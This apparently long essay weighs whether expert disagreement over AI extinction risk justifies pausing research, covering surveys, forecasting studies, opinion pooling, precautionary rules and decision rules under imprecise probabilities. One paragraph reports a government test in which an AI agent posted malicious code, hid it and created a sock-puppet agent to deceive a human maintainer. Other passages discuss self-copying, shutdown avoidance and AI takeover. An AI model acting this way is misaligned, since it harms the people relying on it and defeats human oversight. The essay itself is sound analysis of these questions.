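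A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all questions, roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical member may therefore be far from confident that a colleague with a different forecast is wrong.

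Wording has caused problems for forecasters too. The institute revised a headline result in its *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that the question had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement rather than the event itself. Grace and colleagues describe a larger effect in a study by Ezra Karger and others, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower if they first saw the odds of other very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but probably nobody has much practice at telling a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

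### Who counts as an expert?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought more about AI risk also seemed to give higher estimates. The surveys don't show whether studying the arguments makes people worried or worried people are more likely to study them. Either way, an official who consulted only safety specialists would hear a much higher figure than one who consulted the whole field.

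Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the one in the first row of the 2023 table. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to small changes in the question and two more years of progress in AI.

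Some eminent scientists who have been drawn into the debate say they are not experts in it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because the stakes are high and he does not know how worried he should be. He should probably not be counted as an expert on either side of the disagreement, but his name would add authority to any public list of scientists.

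Asking language models does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered one of the 2023 questions. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but made them less certain. Since the models learn from what people have written, their 10% estimate is hardly independent of human opinion.

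### Eight weeks of argument

A short pause for discussion might bring experts together if they disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

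| Group | Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried (median) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups' final median forecasts differed by a factor of more than 160. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

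Many of the sceptics also saw a danger and regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the sceptics' figure of a 0.12% chance would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths.

Whether this was a disagreement among experts depends on who counts as an expert. All the worried participants were specialists, referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists, so excluding superforecasters would remove most of the sceptical side. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how divided the whole field is.

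The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close the gap by about 5%, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar AI testing organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theory but would respond to a demonstration like this, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. Beyond that, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence, so findings that settled one group's doubts would often not settle the other's. The worried group's best questions were about research on alignment,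 the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

If answering one of the main questions closes only 5% of the gap, a pause that lasts until experts agree could be very long. Answering several questions might close more of the gap, and safety researchers might discover something during the pause that nobody thought to ask about in 2023. But the sceptics wanted to see what real systems do, and a halt to building stronger systems would delay some of that evidence.

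Some evidence of the concrete behaviour that sceptics asked for has begun to appear. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a case from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on a software-sharing site to complete its task, hid what it had done, and set up a second agent that posed as a user to win over the human maintainer. Deceiving a maintainer is still a long way from escaping human control.

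Participants in both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have good reasons, but it also means opinion could shift because a few respected people changed theirs first. A pause that ends when experts agree might then end without much new evidence.

### What the two sides disagree about

Experts' disagreement about extinction from AI is mostly about what will happen. Disputes over public risks are often about values instead, and more evidence does little to resolve those. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort them into five types. They then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements,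 meaning those that would remain even if the two sides agreed on everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The last column adjusts for how much guests talked about each kind of question, since people naturally disagree more often about whatever they discuss most. Guests talked mainly about facts but disagreed about them only half as often as that would predict, and they disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected. Values played a much larger part in disagreements about AI companionship, because people differed over what counts as a real relationship.

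Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people do not always state the values behind their arguments. Koçak and colleagues tried to recover unstated premises, and two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found no invented content. The result also fits the adversarial collaboration, where people had weeks to discuss values they hadn't stated. It seems fairly safe to conclude that both optimists and pessimists think extinction would be terrible.

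Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, disagree about how suddenly dangerous abilities will appear and whether people could recover from a failure. These are questions of fact rather than values, but they have no established answers. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures. He thinks an AI that tried to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that countermeasures only help people who survive their mistakes. He argues that controlling a superintelligence for good would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs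 for a century or more, while the system modified itself.

The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 collaboration disagreed for similar reasons. They had different views on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

They also had different standards of evidence. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments predict the future well. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fate of less intelligent species, since large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are true, but the groups disagreed about which is the better guide to AI. No experiment settles that directly,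 which may be why many hours of discussion changed their views so little.

The groups disagreed partly about timing. Nearly everyone in both groups expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause one of a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI is dangerous in the long run and still see no reason to pause this decade.

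Values matter more in deciding whether to pause than in judging the size of the risk, since people may differ in how much they care about future generations or about sick people whom faster research might help. Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about how dangerous AI is, so their low figure for values should not be applied to arguments about pausing it.

### Where people stood in late 2026

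Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds that post at an organisation called Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to convey that several basic debates about AI are still open. He wants a pause now because he expects those debates to stay open until it is too late to change course.

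Of the positions described here, Irving's comes closest to the disagreement standard, because unresolved debate is a large part of his case. But his 50% estimate already takes that debate into account, so citing the two as separate reasons to pause partly counts the debate twice. If Irving is right that the debates will not be resolved in time, a pause that ends only when experts agree has no foreseeable end.

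Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in Toronto in November. He helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", roughly a 50% chance if development continues as fast as possible. He told the interviewer in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the risk for the next year alone looks more like 10% than 1%.

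Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he also discusses the possibility that humanity survives. His coin flip and Irving's 50% therefore refer to different events over different periods. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of the chance that everyone dies within ten years.

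Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject the picture of the future behind these warnings. Their November paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sets out four theses, none of which is a probability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast that transformation happens. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

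They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to relying mainly on slowing AI's capabilities. They want much more effort to go into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Both they and Irving take advanced AI seriously and want action, but they disagree about whether existing institutions would still constrain a superintelligent system. A survey that asked all of them for a percentage would record how far apart they were, but not this disagreement about causes.

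## What does expected value recommend when experts give different probabilities?

An expected-value calculation uses a single probability of catastrophe. A decision-maker with ten estimates, like the official advised by the hypothetical panel, must first combine them into one, and the choice of formula can determine whether the research stops.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance of catastrophe, B the gain if the research succeeds and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Pausing is worth 0, and going ahead is worth

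(1 − p)B − pL

The two options are equally good when this equals zero, which happens at the break-even probability:

p = B ÷ (B + L)

For the panel, B is 1 and L is 99, so the break-even probability is 1%. Four of the ten experts put the risk higher than that and should want to pause, while the other six put it lower and should want to go ahead.

The break-even probability drops quickly as the stakes rise. If the research would save a million lives and a catastrophe would kill the eight billion people alive today, the break-even probability is about 1 in 8,000. Even the panel's most optimistic members, who put the risk at 1 in 1,000, should then want to stop. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives lowers the break-even probability to 1 in 10 billion. The experts would all have the same reason to pause, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 300.

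This simple version assumes that a pause removes all of the risk and gives up all of the benefit. Most real pauses delay the benefit and remove only part of the risk. A more realistic test is to pause if

reduction in risk × loss > cost of the pause

The loss is 100 units, because a catastrophe would take away the 1 that success would have brought as well as the 99. If a pause reduces the benefit by a tenth, or 0.1 units, it is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 3.66% needs to believe only that the pause would remove about 3% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would have to believe that the pause removes all of it just to break even. If people run the same experiment in the same way after the pause, the pause isn't worthwhile at any probability.

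### Three ways to combine the panel

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a formula. The plain average is the simplest:

(6 × 0.1% + 3 × 2% + 1 × 30%) ÷ 10 = 3.66%

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that 30% becomes about 0.43. It then multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

(0.001001⁶ × 0.02041³ × 0.4286)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0045

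Converted back into a probability, this is about 0.45%. The median is the middle estimate when the ten stand in order, which is 0.1%.

| Method | Combined chance of extinction | Expected value of going ahead | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.66% | −2.66 | Pause |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.45% | +0.55 | Proceed |
| Median | 0.1% | +0.90 | Proceed |

The plain average is correct if one expert has the right answer and nobody can tell which, as the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. In that case, there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 30%, which alone adds 3 percentage points to the average. The plain average also suits expected value, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Using each expert's own estimate, the expected value of going ahead is +0.9 for six experts, −1 for three and −29 for one. These ten values average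 −2.66, the same as in the table.

*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024), a survey of the subject, reports a further argument for averaging the experts' probabilities. If all the experts share the same values and all expect one option to be better, the group's combined probability should not favour the other. Among formulas that produce a single probability, only averaging, with equal or unequal weights, guarantees this. But when there are just two possible outcomes, the geometric mean and the median guarantee it too. The argument therefore matters more if the panel must also consider a third outcome, such as a disaster that kills half of humanity.

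The plain average gives too much influence to the highest estimate. Without the expert at 30%, the other nine would average 0.73% and the research would go ahead. A commenter on the blog post made the same objection using a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a very good investment. An official can give less weight to an expert they trust less, but they would have to cut the dissenter's weight from 10% to about 0.9% to bring the panel's average down to the break-even point. That would require being about 99% sure that the dissenter was wrong.

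The case for the geometric mean is that odds measure evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so an expert who reaches a very low probability may have strong evidence for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each expert therefore gives the third bed almost 50%, and so does the plain average of their forecasts, even though together they have nearly ruled out the other two beds. The geometric method gives the third bed about 95%. This method has also typically been more accurate than the plain average on real forecasting questions.

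That sensitivity to low estimates is dangerous if the experts are overconfident. Suppose the panel's six optimists had said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand. The plain average would fall only from 3.66% to 3.60%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.45% to about one in a million. An official who used the geometric mean would be relying heavily on the optimists' ability to tell those two risks apart.

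Sometimes no kind of average is right. If a coin comes up heads once, someone who started with no idea of its bias should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. If two such people see different tosses and both tosses come up heads, the right combined answer is three-quarters, higher than either person's estimate. If they both saw the same toss, it is still two-thirds. So an official needs to know whether the experts have separate evidence or have all read the same papers.

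The median is useful because no single extreme estimate can move it far. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The organisers usually report the median and the range of the middle half. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, explains that they ask anyone outside that range to give reasons. On this panel, they would ask only the expert at 30%. But the median works much like a majority vote and ignores how worried the minority is. If all four of the more worried experts raised their estimates to 99%, the median would stay at 0.1%.

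For a decision about extinction, the plain average seems the best default. The forecasting record that favours the geometric mean comes from questions whose answers people eventually learned, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone can recognise a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. People who disagree about AI also often start from incompatible assumptions about how the world works, so their disagreement resembles the case where one of them is right and nobody knows who. Roussos cautiously recommends averaging too, but warns that pooling hides value judgements. For example, setting weights by track record requires a rule for scoring forecasts, and somebody has to decide how heavily that rule should penalise experts who dismissed a danger that turned out to be real.

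Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to report that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. That reasonably describes the most likely situation, but expected value also includes the less likely ones. On the panel, the one estimate of 30% accounts for about four-fifths of the expected loss.

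### What disagreement adds

Under all three formulas, disagreement can change the recommendation only by moving the combined probability across the break-even line. If all ten experts had said 3.66%, expected value using the plain average would still recommend a pause.

Still, disagreement tends to raise the plain average when most experts think the risk is tiny, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If nine experts say 0.1%, a more optimistic tenth can lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, while a tenth who says 30% raises it by about 3. This gives a worried minority real influence, which may be part of why people feel that disagreement about extinction is a reason to stop. But the influence comes from the high estimate, not from the disagreement itself. If nine experts said 30%, a tenth who said 0.1% would lower the average by just as much.

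### Should the experts change their minds?

Philosophers disagree about how you should respond when an equally capable person with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion, a debate that Elkin and Pettigrew review. In David Christensen's standard example, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another, just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should lose confidence and treat the two answers as equally likely. Neither may dismiss the other merely for getting a different answer, because a reason for distrust has to be independent of the disputed calculation. Adam Elga defends the general principle, called the equal-weight view, that if you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to be right, you should still think so after you disagree.

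Thomas Kelly at first defended a steadfast view. Suppose two people share the same evidence and one of them has reasoned from it correctly. When they learn that they disagree, they gain two new facts, that one capable person believes the claim and that another rejects it. Kelly argued that these facts cancel out and leave only the original evidence, so the person who reasoned correctly should keep their belief. He later moved to a middle position, on which the right response depends on everything a person knows, including any signs that they made a mistake. Giving both opinions equal weight cannot always be right. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a colleague insists that 2 + 2 is not 4, and the sensible response is to doubt the colleague.

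If the ten panel members each gave all ten estimates equal weight and took the plain average, they would all end up at 3.66%. They would no longer disagree, so the disagreement standard would no longer apply, even though nobody had learned anything new about the research. If they all kept their original estimates, the standard would still apply. It would be odd for a decision about human survival to depend on how much the experts defer to each other.

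The equal-weight view does not determine which formula to use either, since the geometric mean also weights all ten experts equally and gives 0.45%. The steadfast view is of little use to an official who has no opinion of their own to keep. Kelly's later position is more useful, but only to an official who can judge some of the evidence.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Some critics never estimate the chance of extinction. They say that the argument for safety has a hole in it, as Kent did with the Brookhaven collider. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to include this kind of dissent in the calculation. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

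P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A calculation that gave a smaller figure would therefore barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the report's figure were that small and the chance of a mistake were unchanged, the total would still be about one in a million.

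A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the sums are simple and lives depend on them. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions in one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before anyone corrected its safety case for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe a failure.

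A good criticism can therefore greatly increase an official's estimate of the risk. If a critic convinces the official that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, the estimated overall risk rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. That is still well below the panel's break-even point but far above the limits Kent proposed.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, because a flaw in the argument is not evidence of danger. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. For the collider to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody could simply assume such a low figure, and said that the safety report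 should not settle the question. But someone who has other reasons to think the feared mechanism is nearly impossible can accept the formula and still give a much lower figure.

By the same formula, a second, independent argument for safety would reduce the risk. If that argument also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in such a case is still 1 in 1,000, the extra risk drops back to one in a billion. A critic may therefore give a good reason to delay an experiment until someone produces that second argument, even if the experts still disagree afterwards.

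When the calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it can do almost nothing except raise the estimate. This answers the objection that doubt could just as easily lower the estimate, which is true of most arguments. For the same reason, the formula matters much less for AI, where few people rely on a calculation that the risk is extremely low. A small chance of error might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%. Allowing for error can also lower the estimates of people who think extinction is nearly certain. Someone who has an argument that AI will kill everyone with 99% probability, but sees a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 5% if it were, should estimate about 71%.

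### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to critics who dismissed extinction from AI as a distraction, especially the journal *Nature*, which had urged people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price thinks these critics get the burden of proof wrong. Courts demand strong evidence from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than either mistake, so anyone who wants to dismiss it needs a very strong case.

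Price's bar is for taking a risk seriously. He recommends that people concerned with the short-term and long-term dangers of AI work together, and he does not conclude that research should stop. A risk can be worth studying without justifying a pause because studying it sacrifices much less. On the panel's scale, a safety review that sacrifices 0.001 units is worth doing if it lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. A pause that sacrifices 0.1 units has to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times as much.

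At one point Price goes further and suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Every estimate on the hypothetical panel is far above that limit, which would stop the panel's research even if all ten members agreed on 0.1%. The limit also leaves out benefits, which are part of why people accept the risks of flying.

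In his main example, taking a warning seriously meant stopping. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. But expected value would have favoured a delay mainly because waiting for a warmer day had few downsides and would clearly have made the seals safer. People who oppose a pause on AI research usually doubt that it would have few downsides or would make AI much safer.

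### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI. Insurers estimate accident rates from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI or anything much like it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. With a break-even probability of 1%, those two figures would lead to opposite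 decisions.

There are no earlier extinctions on which to judge forecasters, and their track records on other questions do not help either, because scores barely reflect a tendency to overestimate very small risks. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1% would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet on ordinary questions this forecaster would score almost the same as one who always gave the true probability, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Under another common scoring rule it would take about a trillion. Pooling forecasts may not help either, if most forecasters share the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most overestimate the risk, because people who expect AI to be extremely powerful are more likely to study it.

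They also make the political argument that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

Price had already answered a similar objection. He wrote that risk managers nearly always work with rough and disputed probabilities, and that they have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. A government that refuses to give a probability but lets the research continue is acting as though the risk were below the break-even point.

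Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander was happy to favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but suggested that they should also be good policies if the risk is high.

Much of this dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Price places it on people who would dismiss the danger, because a mistake could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who would restrict others, so they leave aside ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. An expected value calculation places the burden on neither side. It weighs the freedom lost and benefits delayed by a pause against the loss from extinction, and the better option is the one with the higher expected value.

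The unreliability objection is a good reason not to treat a figure like 3.66% as a measurement. It also weakens the disagreement standard, which depends on at least one high estimate being credible. If the experts are all guessing, we learn very little about the danger from how far apart their guesses are. Supporters of a pause can reply that this ignorance is what worries them, but then they need a decision rule that works with a range of probabilities.

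## Do precautionary rules make disagreement a sufficient reason to stop?

The precautionary principle is the usual proposal for making decisions when nobody has a reliable probability estimate. Its versions differ in what triggers them and how much they require, and most do not mention disagreement.

### Weak, strong and catastrophe versions

The best-known weak precautionary rule comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Officials who follow this rule cannot delay protection just because experts disagree, but it does not require them to stop anything. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, points out that the rule would not necessarily prohibit risky experiments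 on viruses.

In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Statement. The statement, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even before anyone has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) explains that under a weak version, uncertainty is no reason to avoid precautions, while under a strong one it is a reason to take them. Even so, a precautionary measure could be tighter containment or an outside review rather than a pause.

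Versions of the precautionary principle that apply only to catastrophes cover fewer dangers than other versions but demand more. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes one under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) reserves the principle for total and irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Under this version, if someone suspects that an activity poses such a risk and scientists are not nearly certain that it is safe, the activity's proponents must show that it is.

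Under this last version, credible disagreement about extinction would almost always be enough to stop research, because divided experts lack near certainty that it is safe. But research would also stop if every expert agreed that the risk was 5%. As with the consensus standard, research stops because its safety has not been proven, and disagreement is only one possible reason for that.

### A rule about what to believe

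Some philosophers think the principle should guide beliefs instead of actions. Martin Peterson defended this view in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), after publishing a proof that the principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing actions. One part of Peterson's proposal is a preference for false alarms over missed dangers. Another is the ecumenical principle, which tells officials to consider every expert's view and not only those of the most prominent or influential. It comes with three conditions on belief:

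- officials must believe a claim if and only if every expert believes it;
- they may believe it if and only if at least some experts do;
- they must not believe it if and only if no expert does.

Because the hypothetical panel is split four to six over whether the risk is above the break-even point of 1%, the second condition allows an official to hold either view and to pause or continue the research accordingly. The disagreement alone therefore does not determine whether the research should stop.

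Lee Elkin, who also co-wrote the survey of opinion pooling, replied to Peterson in 2021 that the second condition permits too much, because an official could adopt the opinion of the most eminent experts and ignore the rest, which the ecumenical principle forbids. Peterson had avoided probabilities because a combined figure can look more precise than the evidence behind it, and Elkin shares that worry. If one doctor puts the chance that a treatment works at 30% and another puts it at 90%, the average of 60% hides their disagreement and suggests that the treatment will probably work.

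Elkin's remedy is imprecise probability, which uses a set or range of probabilities when the evidence does not support a single number. The decision-maker adopts the whole set of expert estimates, which is {30%, 90%} for the two doctors and {0.1%, 2%, 30%} for the panel.

The set preserves the disagreement but not how many experts gave each estimate. It would be the same if 998 experts had said 0.1%, one had said 2% and one had said 30%. Adding or removing one expert can change the set greatly, though it hardly changes a median, so an official who uses this method needs to be very careful about who counts as an expert.

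### Deciding with a set of probabilities

Going ahead is worth +0.9, −1 or −29 on the panel's three estimates, and pausing is worth 0. Elkin left open how a decision-maker should choose between options given a set of differing estimates, and decision theorists have proposed several rules.

The most cautious rule is maximin expected value, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989. It recommends the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value is −29 for the research and 0 for stopping, so the research should stop. One estimate above 1% is enough for this result. The research would also stop if all ten experts said 30%, and it would go ahead if their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand but were all below 1%. So even under this rule, the research stops because an estimate is high, not because the experts disagree. Disagreement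 matters because low estimates can't offset the high one, as they could if an official took an average.

A less extreme rule gives some weight to the best case as well. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that Leonid Hurwicz proposed such a rule in 1951 for people whose evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. Hurwicz applied it to the best and worst outcomes. The version for sets of probabilities, α-maximin, applies it to the best and worst expected values. If a is the weight on the worst case, pausing is better when

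−29a + 0.9(1 − a) < 0

or when a is greater than 0.9 ÷ 29.9, about 3%. Very little pessimism is needed. But an official who was 3% sure that the expert at 30% was right, and otherwise trusted the optimists, would do the same sum and reach the same decision. The two differ in what the 3% means. For this second official it is a probability, while under α-maximin it measures how much someone dislikes not knowing the probability.

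Minimax regret recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. Pausing forgoes 0.9 if the optimists are right, and going ahead is 29 worse than pausing if the most worried expert is right, so the rule again recommends pausing.

The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, is much less demanding. It excludes an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. Pausing is better than continuing at 2% and 30% but worse at 0.1%, so both are permissible. Elkin words the rule more strictly, permitting an option only if it has the highest expected value on every probability. Neither option would then be permissible, though an official has to choose one. Walley's version always permits at least one option when the number of options is finite.

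| Rule | Going ahead | Pausing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | −29 | 0 | Pause |
| α-maximin, 10% on the worst case | −2.09 | 0 | Pause |
| α-maximin, 1% on the worst case | +0.60 | 0 | Proceed |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 29 | 0.9 | Pause |
| Maximality | Better at 0.1% | Better at 2% and 30% | Either |

Disagreement like the panel's is therefore enough to stop research under maximin expected value and minimax regret. Under α-maximin, it is enough for anyone who isn't extremely optimistic. Maximality leaves the decision open, so disagreement is not enough under that rule. The economist Truman Bewley, who studied such preferences, assumed that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider. On that assumption, a divided panel would prevent a new experiment from starting but could not stop one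 already running.

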